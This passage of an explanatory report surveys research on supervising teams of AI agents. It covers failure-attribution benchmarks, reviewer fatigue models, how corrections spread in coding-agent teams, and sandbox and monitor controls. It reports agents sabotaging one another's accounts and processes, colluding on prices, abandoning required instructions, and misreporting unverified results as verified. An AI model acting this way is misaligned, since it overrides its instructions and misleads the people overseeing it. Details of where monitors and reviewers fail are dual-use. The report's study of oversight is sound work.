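| Method | Failures | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, automatically generated teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, one hand-built team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When | 69.6%* | 46.7%* |
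| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, a set of much longer runs | 52.3% | 23.6% |

\*From two different language models. The model with 69.6% for the agent had 46.2% for the step.

The methods used different language models, and Luo and colleagues gave theirs the correct answers to the Who&When tasks, so small differences in the table mean little. It is clearer that finding the exact step gets harder as the record gets longer. Records average about 9 steps for the generated teams, about 52 for the hand-built team and 156 in LongRCA. A supervisor would most like help with the long ones.

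Some much higher figures come from errors that researchers planted. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the makers of the Who&When Pro dataset inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so the cause of the failure is certain. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program that found the exact step in 90.9% of these runs. When they trained and tested it on natural failures from another dataset, it found the step in only 27.1% of them.

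Planted errors may be easier to find because planting leaves traces. The program still found 86.8% of them when the researchers hid the content words, so it can't have relied much on the content of the mistakes. When they tested it on types of agent system it had not trained on, it found 49.0% of the planted errors overall, slightly fewer than the 49.4% it would have found by always choosing the last step.

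A supervisor may not need the exact step, though. On the 126 natural failures of the generated teams in Who&When, Duan and colleagues' program ranked the faulty step first 37.5% of the time and in its top three 77.8% of the time. Checking three steps is much less work than reading a whole record.

Even the best result on Who&When would send a supervisor to the wrong agent more than a quarter of the time. In about another fifth of cases, Deng and colleagues' method names the right agent but the wrong step, so the supervisor might correct something that was not the problem.

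The definition of a decisive error also fits some teams badly. Suppose the agents in the two-agent game take turns and both pick 0. Correcting agent 1 to pick 1 leads to the best outcome if agent 2 then adjusts, so agent 1 made the earliest decisive error. But if agent 2 had moved first, the error would have been agent 2's. The label depends only on who went first, because the fault lies in the convention and not in either agent. The definition also requires that only one agent acts at a time, so it doesn't cover parallel coding sessions. And all these results come from finished runs, while a supervisor has to decide where to look before the team has failed.

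### What people miss when they look

People find this work hard too. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and sometimes disagreed until they discussed a case. Nobody knows how often they were right, because researchers use the labels they agreed on as the correct answers when scoring the language models.

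*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find the errors of a single agent that uses a web browser. In the first of three studies, 12 people ran three tasks at once. With the agent, they got the simplest task, adding a pizza to an online order, wrong in one of nine attempts, and a calculation of savings on aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve. Participants found the agent's step-by-step records long and repetitive, and some had trouble picking up a task again after attending to something else. A supervisor who moves between agents has to pick up a task again at every switch.

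The researchers then tried three shorter displays with another 12 people. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which suggests that a clear account of the process can hide a mistake in carrying it out.

The final study, also with 12 people, tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than with the old interface. With so few people, these estimates are rough.

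Tiredness probably makes matters worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of how it might do so. This is a simulation and not a study of real reviewers. A program rates 125 actions by a coding agent for risk, allows the safer ones and sends the rest to a reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

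C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%.

With this capacity, sending every action to the reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions lets 42% through, because the reviewer is less tired when the dangerous ones arrive. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send rises to 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions get through instead of 39%.

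Turan points out that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The model can't show how quickly real people tire. It also overstates how reliable fresh reviewers are, since participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study missed errors within an hour.

All the agents share the supervisor's capacity. If three agents ask for reviews equally often, a capacity of 25 reviews allows about eight for each. An agent that asks too often uses up attention that its teammates may need more.

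### Learning to need less help

One way to save the supervisor's attention is to train agents to need fewer interventions. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user tells an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft, although there is only one. Four of the five models they studied asked such questions in response to more than 80% of clear requests.

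The researchers treated each intervention as marking the moment something went wrong inside the model. They compared the model's internal activity at those moments with its activity when it acted correctly, and found a pattern that predicted whether it was about to ask a question. Changing that pattern turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into correct actions, depending on the model.

In four of the five models, another internal signal correctly showed that the request was clear, even when the model went on to ask about it. The researchers therefore changed the model's activity only when this signal indicated a clear request and the model was about to ask anyway, so it could still ask about unclear requests.

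They measured the remaining work for a supervisor as

burden = (W + 2I) / N

where N is the number of tasks, W is how many the supervisor watched and I is how many of those needed an intervention. The method removed most of this burden in each of three runs, while an instruction in the prompt not to ask needlessly made it worse. But mistakes in tasks that nobody watched don't count, so the burden could also fall because the supervisor was watching less. For this reason, the researchers also counted failures with every task under observation.

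Building the change permanently into the model was less reliable. A targeted change worked consistently in only one of the five models. In three others, training the model to copy the corrections worked better, and results for the fifth varied between runs.

The interventions came from a fixed rule with access to the right answer, although human judges agreed closely with its decisions. The task was also very small, with one agent choosing among three items. If the method worked more widely, it could increase fan-out considerably. For example, if an agent needs attention every 60 seconds and half of its requests are unnecessary, removing those would raise its neglect time to 120 seconds. With an interaction time of 20 seconds, fan-out would then rise from four to seven.

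In a team, an intervention shows only which agent the supervisor corrected, and another agent may have caused the problem. For example, a developer might tell the test session to accept a new data format that the server session introduced by mistake. Training on that correction would teach the test session to work around the mistake and would teach the server session nothing.

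## What happens in teams of language-model agents

A correction typed to one language-model agent helps the team only if it reaches the other agents and they act on it. Software delivers messages fairly reliably, but agents are less reliable at sharing what they know and using what they receive.

### How a correction travels

In Claude Code's agent teams, according to Anthropic's documentation, a message goes to one teammate at a time, so reaching everyone takes a separate message to each. An agent can relay a correction to the others, but the relayed correction may carry less authority, because the software labels it as coming from another session and not from the user. A teammate also can't give permission on the user's behalf. If a developer tells the server session that it may delete an old table, and the server session asks the test session to do it, the test session can't treat that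 request as the developer's approval. This rule stops agents from passing on permissions that nobody gave, but the developer may have to repeat a genuine permission to the test session.

Each teammate loads the project's instruction file when it starts, so a correction to that file reaches every teammate that starts later. The documentation describes this loading only at startup, so a supervisor can't assume that teammates already running will receive the change.

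Agents can also pick up behavior from a shared record without exchanging any messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents sold goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they soon agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

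A new Claude Code teammate receives a starting prompt from the lead, the session that assigns the work, but not the lead's conversation with the user. If the user corrected the lead earlier in that conversation, the teammate learns of the correction only if the lead includes it in the prompt.

The supervisor can also correct the lead agent and let it instruct the others. This takes only one message from the supervisor, but the others then depend on the lead's version of the correction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 59 failed runs by teams in which a manager assembled a group of experts. In ten of these runs, the manager gave the experts a garbled version of the task or a different task, so they never saw the real question.

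A lead may also check less than its role implies. Claude Code can require a teammate to write a plan and send it to the lead for approval before changing anything, but the software approves the plan on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. A plan based on outdated instructions would therefore be approved.

### One plan in two versions

Suppose a lead starts three teammates to build a booking website, one for the server, one for the web page and one for the tests. Each starting prompt includes the same plan, in which the server sends dates with the day first, as in 05/03/2027. The developer realises that American customers will read this as May 3, opens the server agent's session and tells that agent to put the year first, as in 2027-03-05.

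The server session changes its code. The test session still has the old plan, so it writes tests that expect the day first, and they fail. To the test session, this looks like a mistake in the server code. It may report the mistake to the lead, which also has the old plan and may agree. It may even change the server code back. The developer then sees failing tests and could easily conclude that the server session misunderstood the correction.

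In the two-agent game, 0 can stand for the old plan and 1 for the new one. Correcting only one agent is worse than correcting neither, because it raises the loss from 1 to 2. If the teammate adopts the correction with probability p, the expected loss is 2(1 − p), which is below 1 only if p is more than one half.

Larger teams need more reliable teammates. Suppose the same costs apply to a larger team, with a cost of 2 whenever only some of the agents have switched. If m teammates each adopt the correction independently with probability p, correcting the first agent lowers the expected cost only if

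pᵐ > ½

So p must be above 0.71 with two teammates, 0.87 with five and 0.93 with ten. But agents that run on the same model may all respond the same way. If they always switch together or not at all, p only has to be above 0.5, whatever the size of the team.

The developer could avoid the problem by sending the new format to the lead and all three teammates. They could also put the format in one file and tell each agent to read it before continuing, which would make later changes easier.

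### When instructions conflict

Anthropic's researchers tested a much more severe conflict. They told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, but gave each copy a different target language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. The researchers ran the test 120 times with each model, for four hours at a time.

Each agent soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to keep shutting down the others' programs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent forcing out the others or with no settlement.

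When a correction reaches only some of the agents in a team, they can also end up with incompatible instructions and no explanation. The conflict would probably be milder in an ordinary team, because the agents know they have teammates and usually share most of their goals. The supervisor can still help by telling the other agents that the change was deliberate, even if their own work stays the same.

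Agents can also abandon an instruction when they settle a conflict peacefully. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their programs and keep the fastest. The agents with slower programs then gave up the programming language their instructions required. Similarly, teammates might persuade a corrected agent to drop the correction, especially if they have good arguments and the agent doesn't know why the supervisor wanted the change.

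### Information that the group doesn't use

In another of Anthropic's experiments, which is closer to an ordinary correction, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the worse option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

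Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Each figure comes from 400 trials. Sometimes an agent never mentioned its own information, and sometimes it didn't press the point once the others had agreed.

An agent that has just received a correction is in a similar position, because it knows something the rest of the group doesn't. A direct instruction from the user probably carries more weight than one fact among many, but the results are still a good reason to tell every agent about an important correction instead of relying on one to convince the others.

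Making agents more willing to believe one another would create a different problem, because an agent that accepts every relayed correction would also accept a teammate's mistakes. In a related test, an agent made decisions using information from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 was still right about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

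Agents may also act before reading what others have sent them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks such as a group food order. In all four settings, groups in which each simulated user had a separate agent did worse than a single agent serving everyone. Blocking agents from placing an order until they had read their messages fixed more failed group orders than running the task again. In a task with a shared budget, naming a team leader and stating clear priorities helped instead.

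A supervisor of coding agents can set a similar condition. Claude Code lets users attach a program that runs whenever a teammate tries to mark a task as complete, and the program can refuse and send feedback. In the booking example, it could reject any test that still used the old date format, so the developer wouldn't need to check whether the test session had applied the correction.

### How old mistakes survive

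Shared text also preserves mistakes. Wang and colleagues traced how errors persisted in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from the Who&When dataset. They had a Claude model read each run and record where the error began, how it spread, and whether anything contradicted it. In the Who&When runs, the error typically began about 18% of the way through. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept and reused the mistaken information.

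In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the team failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven. In 41, an agent had received the evidence but never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the team responded in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Only four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the team soon got stuck again.

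That last result follows partly from the method. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and in each they recorded the earliest error whose effects lasted until the end, which excluded any error the agents had fully repaired. In 11 of the Who&When runs, the recorded error came later than the one human experts had marked as decisive, mostly because the agents had fixed the earlier one. The study therefore shows how errors persist in failed runs, but not how often teams correct them.

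The model also judged which safeguards could have detected each error and reached the information it affected.

| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached (of 95) | Runs where it was the most direct safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| A task description and limits fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the files, pages or tools they describe | 41 | 17 |
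| A rule that stops a team that is stuck | 38 | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 | 4 |

These are judgements about written records. Nobody reran the teams with the safeguards added, and no person checked the model's records against their own. The model's low rating for human review is especially hard to interpret because no people took part in any of the runs.

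Correcting only the visible mistake may not be enough. In the records, one agent usually formed a false belief and sent it to another, which then acted on it. If a supervisor corrects only the second agent, the first can still send the same belief again. Returning an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 others the failure would have recurred because the problem was already in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop.

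### Editing a message and running the team again

A supervisor can deal with both the faulty plan and its later copies by returning the whole team to the point where the plan was sent and changing it there. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this called AGDebugger. It saves the state of every agent before the team processes each message. When a user edits an old message, the tool restores all the agents to that moment and lets them continue from the new version. The agents then have no memory of the original message or anything that followed it.

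In the main part of the user study, eight people tried to steer a team of five agents towards the right answer to a question that the team consistently got wrong. One question was how many times a certain baseball player had batted in 1977. An agent called the Orchestrator planned the work, and others searched the web, read files, and wrote and ran code. Each participant had 30 minutes and a list of errors that earlier participants had found.

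Only two of the eight participants got the team to produce the right answer, both by editing messages near the start. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading off the result. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits had less effect because the model also reads the earlier messages and may give them more weight. One participant resorted to capital letters to tell the agents not to summarise a page.

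Participants made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions. They often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because the same message can lead to different results each time. The study had too few participants and questions (only two) to give a reliable success rate, but it suggests that a supervisor should correct the earliest message that contains the mistake.

Finding that message takes time. The two original runs contained 71 and 90 messages. In an earlier part of the study, six other people spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried any edits. Knowing how the agents worked also helped. Some participants gave the web agent a single instruction to visit three sites. This seemed reasonable but failed because the agent could handle only one step per instruction.

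*DoVer* reports that several interventions can each repair the same failed task. This suggests that a supervisor may not always need to find the agent at fault, as long as they can correct an agent whose work affects the result.

When a user goes back to an earlier message, AGDebugger can restore an agent's memory, but it can't unsend an email. It returns the web agent to the right page and scroll position but doesn't fully restore the website's state. Going back also discards any good work the team did after the edited message, which could be a large loss after several hours of coding.

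Claude Code's agent teams lack this kind of team-wide reset. The rewind command acts on the lead's conversation but doesn't restore teammates running in the same terminal. A developer who rewinds the lead could therefore create the same problem as in the booking example, leaving the lead and its teammates with different versions of events.

### When the supervisor is also a model

A model can read much faster than a person, so it can step in before a mistake spreads. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a supervising model that intervenes while a team is working. Simple rules trigger the supervisor when an agent causes an error, repeats itself or receives a very long text. The supervisor then reads the overall task, along with that agent's own task and recent actions. When an agent seems to be working inefficiently, the supervisor also reads the record of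 the whole team.

The supervisor can let the agent continue, add a hint, correct the text the agent has just received, or call another agent to check the facts. Each correction goes to one agent. If it arrives in time, the teammates never receive the faulty information.

On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, the team answered 50.9% correctly with or without the supervisor. The supervisor reduced the average number of tokens per question by 29.7%, from about 528,000 to 371,000. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 26.9% on the hardest questions and fell from 53.5% to 51.2% on those of medium difficulty. Each change amounts to two questions, so both may be due to chance.

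The supervisor therefore reduced the team's token use without making it more accurate on a single attempt. Some of the reduction may reflect how wasteful the original team was. AWorld, another agent system in the same comparison, answered 60% of questions correctly with about 128,000 tokens per question, though the systems also differed in their tools. Lin and colleagues' main results measure the success of the whole team, so they don't show whether correcting one agent changed what its teammates did.

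A supervising model avoids some of the limits on human attention, but it may miss the same errors as the agents it supervises, especially if they run on the same model. In the main GAIA test, the supervisor and the team both ran on GPT-4.1.

### Teams of dozens or a thousand

Larger teams can fail even when no single agent has made an obvious mistake. Anthropic's researchers asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a web-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The 80-agent groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code), respectively, but completed few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

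Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes into the shared code, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high rate of accepted changes while also doing substantial work on shared files. Keeping to separate files limits the damage one agent's mistake can do to the others, as it did for the developers who divided work between their coding sessions. It also makes a correction to one agent's code less likely to affect another agent's.

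In some runs, the researchers made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, but the games were poor with or without this hierarchy. A supervisor who corrects only the lead agent can't assume that the lead's instructions will keep a large team coordinated.

Agents running on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. So when a supervisor finds an error in one agent's work, others with similar instructions may have made it too, even if they never communicated. Every agent that made the error needs the correction.

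In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They started programs that sent requests 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs. Slowing down one agent would have made little difference to the queue, and that agent would probably have lost its chance of getting a job accepted. A shared limit on requests would work better than correcting any one agent.

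Some large teams do succeed with little human direction. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on shared code without active human intervention and wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions.

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. In 28.7 hours, the team reproduced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. No researcher steered the work, but the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going.

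Supervision consisted mainly of checks on individual actions. Each agent worked in an isolated sandbox with no internet access. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. These checks can block or flag an unsafe action by any agent, but they don't alert the team when its plan is wrong.

Keeping track of shared work mattered more to the proof itself. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. A platform with a shared map of proved and unproved statements solved this. The attempt using that platform took 11 days. During that time, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, according to Anthropic's paper on the proof. The team of 1,000 instead used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record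 finished work.

A supervisor could also use a database like this to spread a correction. The supervisor would need to send 999 messages to reach all the helpers, whereas one changed entry would reach every agent that read it. A mistake in that entry could spread just as widely. Martin and colleagues didn't test how corrections spread through the database, because nobody corrected the team during the run.

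Mathematical proof is also an unusually safe setting for shared work. Lean rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, so one helper's error can't become an accepted result that others build on. Most software projects have no check that strict. Tests catch only the errors someone thought to look for, and in the booking example, the tests enforced the old plan.
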